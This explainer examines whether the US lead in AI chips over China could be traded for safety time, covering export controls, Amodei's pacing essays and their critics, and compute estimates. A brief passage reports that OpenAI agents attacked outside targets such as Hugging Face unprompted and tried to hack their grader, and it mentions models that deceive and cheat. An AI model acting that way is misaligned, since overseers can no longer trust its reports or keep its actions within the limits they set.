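# Spending the US lead in AI chips on safety

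## What does it mean to spend a chip lead on safety?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and American companies design the most capable of these chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale to China of these chips and of the tools and memory used to make them. The controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, or compute, than American developers have, and the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Spending this lead on safety means accepting a smaller lead in order to put time or compute into making AI systems safe. For instance, a developer might test a model for longer before selling it, or use some of its chips for safety research. Supporters think the United States can be this cautious as long as it is ahead. Opponents reply that the lead is too short to give any of it up.

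Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He supposed a two-year US lead and suggested spending six months of it "to ensure that the things we build ourselves are safe", which would leave the United States eighteen months ahead.

### Why AI development needs so many chips

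Developers use chips to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better models, and to serve customers. The link between chips and capability is clearest in training, where models improve smoothly as developers use more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) illustrates this with made-up figures in which each equal step in capability costs ten times as much as the one before: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

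A country with ten times the compute of its rival is far less than ten times as far along. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Any argument that converts a lead in chips into a lead in months relies on an estimate of this kind.

Developers also learn to get more out of each chip. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that this doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models, which are worth so much more. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had just alarmed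 investors, reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. On this view, the controls matter little for any single model of early 2025 but a great deal later, once a frontier developer needs more chips than a grey market can supply.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

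The first sweeping controls came in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as unilateral and as applying beyond US territory. They limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The American company Nvidia shipped China the H800, a chip whose slower connections kept it within the limit. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections. In October 2023 the government updated the controls to ban the H800. Nvidia's H20, which is weak at training but good at inference (running a finished model), stayed legal. Amodei wanted it banned as well, because newer models that reason at length before answering rely more and more on inference.

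Near its end, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The rule was meant partly to keep Chinese companies from getting chips through front companies in other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and later that year loosened the controls on sales to China itself. In a protest letter to the commerce secretary, security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration called the change "a strategic misstep" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025).

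NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the mixed rules in place by September 2026. The most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment remained off limits. Trump was open to selling China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, but Beijing had avoided it to develop its own industry. Chinese companies could also rent the best American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. This is legal because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Late in the year, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still counted rented chips among Chinese developers' resources, but said this access "could be getting cut off soon".

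### Leads in compute, in models and in deployment

A country can lead in compute, in model capability, or in deployment, which is the use of AI in factories, offices, armies and foreign markets. The size of the American lead differs across the three, and the US may not lead in deployment at all.

The United States leads China in compute by a factor of ten or more on several measures, and in models by a matter of months. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best in deployment, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. The post describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which means accepting models that are a year or two behind and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the Americans do. Anthropic shares part of this worry. It divides deployment into adoption at home and distribution abroad, and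 ranks both below model capability, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) does not think a ranking of models can settle which country is stronger, since an American model might solve the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He wants anyone who invokes the lead to say which capability it is in, how large it is, how long it will last, and what it lets one side do to the other. That is a fair demand of anyone who wants to spend the lead or hoard it. If the danger is Chinese cyberattacks that American defences cannot stop, the relevant lead is in cyber capability, and a six-month gap on general tests is only a rough guide to it.

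Export controls act directly on compute. They affect models through compute, but this effect is weaker when Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). They affect deployment less, mainly by limiting how many users and machines a Chinese developer can serve. A slowdown uses up the US lead in models, which is measured in months. The United States could therefore have a large lead in compute without having many months to spend.

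### The argument and its premises

Amodei's example was an answer to a dilemma he described to ChinaTalk. If the United States and China are level, both have such strong economic and military reasons to press on that neither will stop for safety. He also accepted the usual objection to American safety laws, that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed itself down. One law can solve this problem among American companies by binding them all, but no authority stands above Washington and Beijing. Nor did Amodei think the evidence of danger in early 2025 was nearly strong enough to make two rival powers hold back. His guess was that a lead over China would ease the dilemma, because the United States could give up part of it for safety and stay ahead, though he added that this might be futile.

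Four premises carry the argument.

1. The controls create a lead. Chips have to be a real constraint on Chinese developers, and the shortage has to show up as delay in their models. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name scarce compute as a chief obstacle and blame the controls for it. The delay is smaller than the shortage might suggest, however. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute at roughly sixteenfold and the gap between models at about six months.

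2. The lead lasts until caution is most needed. Amodei thought that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, which he considered too late to matter, because he placed the critical period between 2026 and 2030. The nearer threat is that smuggling, renting and copying close the gap within that period. Washington is also less free to tighten the rules than it once was. According to NDTV, its main difficulty is to hold China back without provoking new Chinese limits on rare earths, which go into missiles and drones.

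3. Slowing down costs less than the lead. In the example, six months of care cost six of twenty-four months. That assumes that Chinese developers keep their old speed while the Americans slow down. If they sped up, the price would be higher. If much of their progress comes from following American work, a slower leader would slow them too and the price would be lower, which is what ChinaTalk's later article argues.

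4. The time reduces risk. Useful safety work has to exist to fill the months, and developers have to do it. Rivalry among American companies could defeat this premise even if the other three held, because a company that is ahead of China may still be level with a competitor down the road.

With the 24-month lead Amodei imagined, the US could spend six months on safety and still be comfortably ahead. If the lead is only six or seven months, spending six would leave almost nothing, and the late-2026 estimates are closer to that than to 24 months.

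Amodei also prefers export controls because they widen the US lead by slowing China, without requiring American developers to speed up. He said of speeding up that "the more of that you do, the less time you have to be careful". If American developers gain six months on China by skipping six months of tests, they give up the testing time that the lead was meant to provide. If controls slow Chinese developers instead, American developers can use the extra months to be careful. In economists' terms, acceleration moves the country along a fixed trade-off between its margin over China and its caution at home, while controls shift the trade-off so that it can have more of both. Amodei claimed this only "to some extent", and he still expected the United States to need some acceleration.

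The claim is true, but it leaves open how the extra months would be used. Shortly before the interview, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei had defended the same controls for a different reason. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead", because AI systems that help to build better AI systems could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one. Someone who hopes for that outcome has a reason to keep the extra months instead of using them for safety, since the lead is supposed to grow by itself. A government that adopts the controls still has to choose between extending the lead and using it for safety.

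### From a "healthy lead" to pacing

The idea predates Amodei's interview. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, whose chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a "healthy lead" over China would be decisive for safety during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. At some critical moment, he wrote, the leading country might have to delay by six months to gain assurance that its systems are safe, or move a large share of its compute from new capabilities to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead for such purposes. A two-year lead would give it enough time, but with only two months it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race. He had little faith in a treaty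 as an alternative, because either side could break out of it too easily.

The lead Aschenbrenner had in mind was mainly in algorithms, not chips. He thought this advantage might soon be worth as much as a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger, but he feared that Chinese spies would steal the algorithms, so his first demand was better security at the AI companies. He welcomed export controls on chips, but he thought that Chinese factories could already make good enough chips at somewhat higher cost, and that electric power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China builds power plants much faster than the United States does. In Amodei's 2025 version of the argument, the lead to be spent is one that export controls produce.

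*2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, set a target of a 12 to 24 month lead over China. It estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead and said that it "may be possible to lock in" the larger lead if the United States and its allies stopped China from accessing American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. In its favourable scenario, China does not match an American developer's 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. The paper also repeats the general safety argument that a close race puts pressure on companies to release models without prudent tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate.

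The 12 to 24 months are thus a policy goal that depends on measures Congress and the administration had not taken. The figure comes from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would gain from those measures. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) notes that Anthropic's paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and cloud access. The paper describes "breathing room" in which democracies can set rules and norms, but does not say how many of the months Anthropic would give up for slower development.

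Amodei came closer to that question on 12 September 2026, when he asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve its models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. First, he wrote, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet.

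The essay uses "pacing" to mean developing AI at a rate that gives companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training and technical progress would continue. The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would require government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

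The essay also argues that more time can now reduce risk. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which makes them worth studying. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

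Amodei argues that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than that, he warns, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies had tried to avoid, and if they escaped disaster they could dominate democracies militarily. To hold China back, he also wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access, and protect their models from theft (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

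The lead limits how long the United States can delay, and that limit has become central to the argument since 2025. In the interview, the lead was four times as long as the delay. In the essay, the useful delay is a year or two, while common estimates of the model gap are well under a year. On those figures, the lead alone is too short to cover the delay. Either the controls must first widen it, or Chinese developers must slow down too, through an agreement or because they have less American work to follow. The New Indian Express objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, since the controls are supposed to add the months that the slowdown uses up, but the lead has to widen first. Tighter controls take time to affect models, and Amodei's own warning about agent swarms has a horizon of 6 to 12 months.

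In *America First*, a newsletter post from about August 2026, mtslive doubts that China needs to set the limit and asks whether the United States could pace frontier development on its own, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. Amodei has since published a second part of his essay. It proposes principles for legislation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

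### The case against spending any of it

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposing case in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Like Amodei, he measures the lead in months and regards losing it as a grave danger. By his estimate, a six-month delay would leave the United States zero to three months ahead if China kept its pace. Someone who accepts that estimate and that condition can fully agree with Amodei's 2025 example and still oppose spending any of the lead.

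Trump rejects the slowdown on broader grounds. Two days after the essay appeared, he called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and The New Indian Express adds that he dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax". If he is right about that, spending even a very long lead on caution would gain no safety. He still shares Amodei's aim of staying ahead of China, according to NDTV, and he has kept the controls on the most advanced chips.

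Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that pacing would help China. He sees two ways to win the AI race: reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else, or supply the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, on which the rest of the world builds. He thinks the plan threatens both. Inspections, tests before release and recalls by a model's owner do not suit models that anyone can copy. China is also already ahead in open models, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Amodei's ceiling does not answer the objection about open models, because it limits the slowdown to the American lead in capability and the US has no lead in open models.

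Some critics question the motive behind such rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that they would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. This suspicion does not change estimates of how long the lead is, but it matters for who would write the rules and whether companies would use the extra months for safety. Shultz supports embedded evaluators but objects to the hostility towards China. He also rejects Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" loss of control over their systems, and points to OpenAI's own admissions of worrying behaviour by its models. If Shultz is right, American companies would have to change their conduct before extra months did much good.

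Another, more theoretical objection draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, cited by The New Indian Express, that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. According to the newspaper, that outcome disappears from the model when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not have the same effect. Controls might still slow the laggard down, and the argument for spending the lead strictly requires only that.

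Delay also does harm at home, whatever China does. Amodei opens his essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, a slower pace means that more people die before cures arrive. He accepts this because he thinks the risk of going faster is greater.

### Forms that spending can take

Proposals differ in what they slow down, and they draw on different parts of the lead.

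| Form | What the developer does | What slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing | Extends the checks on a model before release | Release, for as long as the tests last |
| Delayed release | Holds a finished model back while work on its successors continues | Public use, while capability inside the company keeps growing |
| Compute moved to safety research | Gives alignment work chips that would have gone to new capabilities | Research on new capabilities |
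| Capped research compute | Accepts a ceiling on chips for training and experiments, perhaps with limits on AI systems that do AI research | Growth in capability |
| Pause | Stops training more capable models | All growth in capability, until the pause ends |

ChinaTalk's later article does not count delayed release as pacing, because a company's best models still improve as fast as before. Such a delay mostly spends the lead in deployment, because customers, and the armed forces if they buy the same products, get each model later. It protects the public from a flawed product but does little about accidents inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to cover the period before release, since they would examine training as well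 as finished models.

The forms of spending that restrict compute use up the lead in models, and how much they use up depends on how the limit works. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every year and it permanently moves half of it to safety research. Its capability research then has as much compute as it would have had a year earlier, so it stays one year behind its old path. A fixed ceiling on compute sets the developer back more, because the gap keeps growing for as long as the ceiling lasts. A pause has the same effect but more strongly, and how much of the lead it uses up depends almost entirely on when it ends.

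It is also hard to tell whether a developer has slowed down. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* in September 2026, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the term "pacing" to "pause". Inspectors can count chips and check a release date, but they would find it much harder to verify a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

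## How much more AI compute does the United States have than China?

By the broadest recent estimates, the United States has six to nine times as much AI compute as China. Other published figures range from three times to more than 100 times as much, mostly because estimators count different things. Some count all the chips a country has, while others count only one year's production. Some leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and some compare single developers instead of countries.

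To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip with twice the H100's peak operations per second counts as two H100s, and Nvidia's H20 counts as about 0.15.

### The published estimates

Several estimates come from American think tanks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects the number of chips in each country at the end of 2025, using data from the consultancy SemiAnalysis. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives each country's share of total compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecasts how much compute each country will add in 2026. Two more IFP figures come second-hand, one from the Hudson Institute and the other from ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown.

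Research groups that specialise in AI have made their own estimates. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* and Parrack's (2026) *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, give national totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has the most detailed count of Chinese chips, including smuggled and rented ones.

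| Source and date | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for end of 2025 | Number of chips, without smuggled or rented ones | 14.3 million to 4.6 million (3 to 1) |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 data | Total compute | About 5 to 1 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Shares of total compute | 77% to 12% (6 to 1) |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | H100-equivalents China can use, against the rest of the world's | 17 million to 2.8 million (6 to 1) |
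| Parrack, October 2026 | Total compute | About 9 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | A leading US developer and a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 to 1 |
| IFP, reported by ChinaTalk, 2026 | Leading developers, rented chips included | About 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic, May 2026, citing "one study" | Compute available if the US tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 |
| IFP, forecast for 2026 | Compute added in the year, with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 |
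| Epoch AI, estimate for 2026 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | 23 million to 0.88 million (26 to 1) |
| IFP, reported by the Hudson Institute, estimate for 2026 | US and Huawei output, in equivalents of Nvidia's newer B300 | 6.89 million to 62,000–160,000 (43 to 111 to 1) |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Production of AI compute | About 50 to 1 |

### Which chips count as China's

The 3 to 1 ratio from CSIS understates the American lead because it counts every chip equally. About 1.9 million of the 4.6 million Chinese chips in that projection are H20s and similar weakened chips. ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million H20s in China, which add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in processing power is larger than the gap in chips. But H100-equivalents are also biased because they ignore memory, and the H20 has so much memory that ChinaTalk considers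 it arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

The Chinese total also depends on whether it includes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made 904,000 H100-equivalents and bought 460,000 legally from abroad. It estimates that another 452,000 were smuggled in and that Chinese companies rent 1,026,000 in foreign data centres. For the world total, it uses an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million. The following ratios assume that the United States can use every chip China cannot, which somewhat exaggerates the American share. Counting only China's home-made and legally imported chips, the American lead is about 14 to 1. Including smuggled chips reduces it to 10 to 1, and including rented chips as well reduces it to 6 to 1. Renting has a large effect because each rented chip is subtracted from the American total and added to the Chinese one.

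Smuggled and rented chips are also the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the Chinese total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, which by the same arithmetic puts the US lead between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. A second ChinaTalk author also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure without rented chips.

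Ownership figures overstate the American lead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists each chip under the company that owns it, so a chip that the Chinese company ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia appears as Oracle's. The dataset also leaves out smuggled chips.

### Why the production figures are so much higher

The largest ratios compare what each country makes in a year. They count chips designed by American companies as American production, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 50 to 1, which fits the IFP estimates reported by the Hudson Institute only if Huawei's output is near the top of IFP's range. Epoch AI gives a lower ratio, 26 to 1, because it estimates that Huawei makes more chips, many of them with foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2026 would be almost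 200 times smaller than Nvidia's.

Because America adds compute so much faster, its lead in total compute should grow. ChinaTalk's estimates of 17 million for the United States and 2.8 million for China give a lead of about 6 to 1. Adding Epoch AI's figures for 2026 production would raise it to about 11 to 1 within a year if all of Nvidia's chips went to the United States and China got only Huawei's. The actual lead should be smaller because China continues to rent and smuggle chips and Nvidia has customers in other countries, so Parrack's 9 to 1 for October 2026 is plausible.

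Policy can change these additions quickly. IFP's 31 to 1 applies if the United States bans all exports of AI chips to China and smuggling stops. IFP expected the ratio to fall below 4 to 1 if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China. Trump declined to allow those sales. Anthropic's 11 to 1 is the lead that the United States would have after tightening its export controls.

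### From nine to one between countries to 3.5 to one between developers

A country's compute is divided among many companies, and the division can differ between countries. The lead of one developer over another is

lead between developers = lead between countries × (US developer's share of US compute ÷ Chinese developer's share of Chinese compute).

Parrack's two figures are consistent only if the last factor is about 0.39, which means that the leading Chinese developer's share of its country's compute is about two and a half times as large as the leading American developer's share of US compute. For example, suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. If the American developer uses 14 units and the Chinese developer uses 4, the US lead is 9 to 1 between the countries and 3.5 to 1 between the developers.

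American AI compute is spread across many companies and uses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but their own AI developers use only part of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent chips to outside customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few. Google and Meta also use chips to select advertisements and recommend content. Chinese compute is also divided, as the AI Futures Project notes, but the total is smaller, and a few large companies could hold much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces a dataset that should provide better figures on single developers, with estimates of how much compute five of the top developers use.

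IFP's 16 to 1 is hard to reconcile with Parrack's 3.5 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, IFP compares the top American developers with the Chinese ones, so some of the difference could come from comparing groups instead of pairs. But if each American developer had 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, the American group would need more than four times as many developers as the Chinese group to reach 16 to 1. China has several serious developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, so the two estimates probably differ on how much compute the developers have. 80,000 Hours instead uses 16 to 1 as a ratio between the countries, which is well above the other national estimates.

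China could also narrow the gap between Chinese and American developers by pooling the chips it already has. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough compute for one developer to match the Americans. In the example above, a Chinese developer with all 10 of its country's units would be close to the American leader's 14. Full pooling is unlikely because it would leave other Chinese companies with no compute to train models or serve users, but partial pooling is possible. China's main state programme for pooling compute, the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022 and aimed for only 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). By comparison, CSIS put the H100s of the five major American developers at about 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024.

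The compute lead of US developers over Chinese developers matters most for a slowdown. If the United States limits the compute its leading developers may use for research, their lead over a Chinese rival may be 3.5 to 1 before the limit takes effect. The national ratio of 9 to 1 is more relevant to deployment.

### What holds back Chinese chipmaking

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has to use older machines and print a layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and goes wrong more often. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's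 new Rubin chips fits 224 million. It expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

Huawei could make up for coarser transistors with larger chips, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. The yield, which is the share of pieces that work, falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² chips working. Huawei's strongest AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400 mm², probably to raise the yield, which is the share of pieces that work. At the defect rate in the example, the yield would rise from about 18% to 35%. But using smaller pieces makes the chip weaker. At the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, the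 Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of the four-year-old H100.

Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use slower memory, 430,000 will use HBM from the foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling, only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

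Processors are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC has enough advanced capacity to make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year, if it made nothing else. Huawei would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them into finished chips. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is projected to increase its output from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

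More memory will not be enough for Huawei to close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. In Epoch AI's model for 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying these gives the compute gap of almost 200 to 1. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the gap narrows only to about 100 to 1.

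### Is Huawei making 4% of Nvidia's compute?

Anthropic's 2026 paper cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025. They are McGuire's high case, though Anthropic presents them as a plain forecast. For that case, he doubled his main estimate of Huawei's production to two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His main estimate of one million and then two million chips would be under 3% of Nvidia's processing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

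The 2026 figure has held up well so far. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is midway between McGuire's two cases, and Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips instead of the 6.75 million he assumed. Huawei's share is then 3.8%, or 6% at most. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei can grow rapidly and still produce only a tiny fraction of what Nvidia does, because Nvidia is growing too.

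The 2% figure may be too high for 2027. Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028, unless Huawei finds more memory abroad.

These shares are based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's chips may do worse in practice because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running finished models, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share by that measure to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The controls may therefore hold back Chinese training for longer than they hold back the use of Chinese models.

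### How long the lead could last

Epoch AI and McGuire both expect the American lead in chipmaking to last through the period they examine. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In an optimistic case for China, where its HBM capacity grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia may already make close to 100 million in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast covers 2026 to 2030, the years Amodei considers critical. The AI Futures Project is less optimistic and expects the American lead to stay about the same size, since Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025 and paid more for their compute.

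An older Epoch AI forecast suggests that predictions about this gap can be wrong. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips were catching up, from about a tenth of the power of the best Western chip in 2018 to a third by the time of the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI now puts the gap between the newest chips at about sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold by 2027.

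Some financial analysts sound far more confident about China. Bernstein Research expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed its demand for them by 2028, Forkast reports. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will fill 86% of a $67 billion Chinese market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Neither forecast implies that China will match American compute, because China could meet its own demand and still have far fewer chips if its companies buy far fewer. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. Unlike Bernstein, he expects Chinese demand to exceed Chinese supply by a growing margin.

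The sources disagree more directly about high-bandwidth memory. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one product generation behind and predicts a chance to catch up around 2028, while Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations. Even if Futurum is right, China would still have to make the new memory in large quantities, and Epoch AI's optimistic case already allows for a very fast expansion of production.

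Chinese engineers could also find a way around the missing machines. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and hoped for volume manufacturing by 2027, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines of this kind will arrive before 2030. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits so that old machines can produce the density of a much newer process. China can still import many of the tools for stacking. But Huawei has scheduled its first stacked AI chip for 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack finer circuits two years before that, in 2028.

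Washington could shrink the lead much sooner by allowing chip sales to China. McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would account for only about 9% of the compute Nvidia produces that year.

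## How do American chips still reach Chinese developers?

Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres abroad, buy smuggled ones, import the weaker chips that the US government allows, and use graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Renting is the largest channel. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice as many as smugglers have brought into China. The first US rule aimed specifically at renting took effect only on 19 November 2026.

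### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China that an American seller will accept. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist describe two ways to arrange one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Shell companies in third countries can buy small batches of chips from resellers and send them on to China. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud company abroad, which has a plausible reason to order large numbers of chips directly from server makers and can then forward some of them to China.

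Smugglers often use simple disguises. Chinese dealers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. In a case that 80,000 Hours describes, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Reselling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise them. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces.

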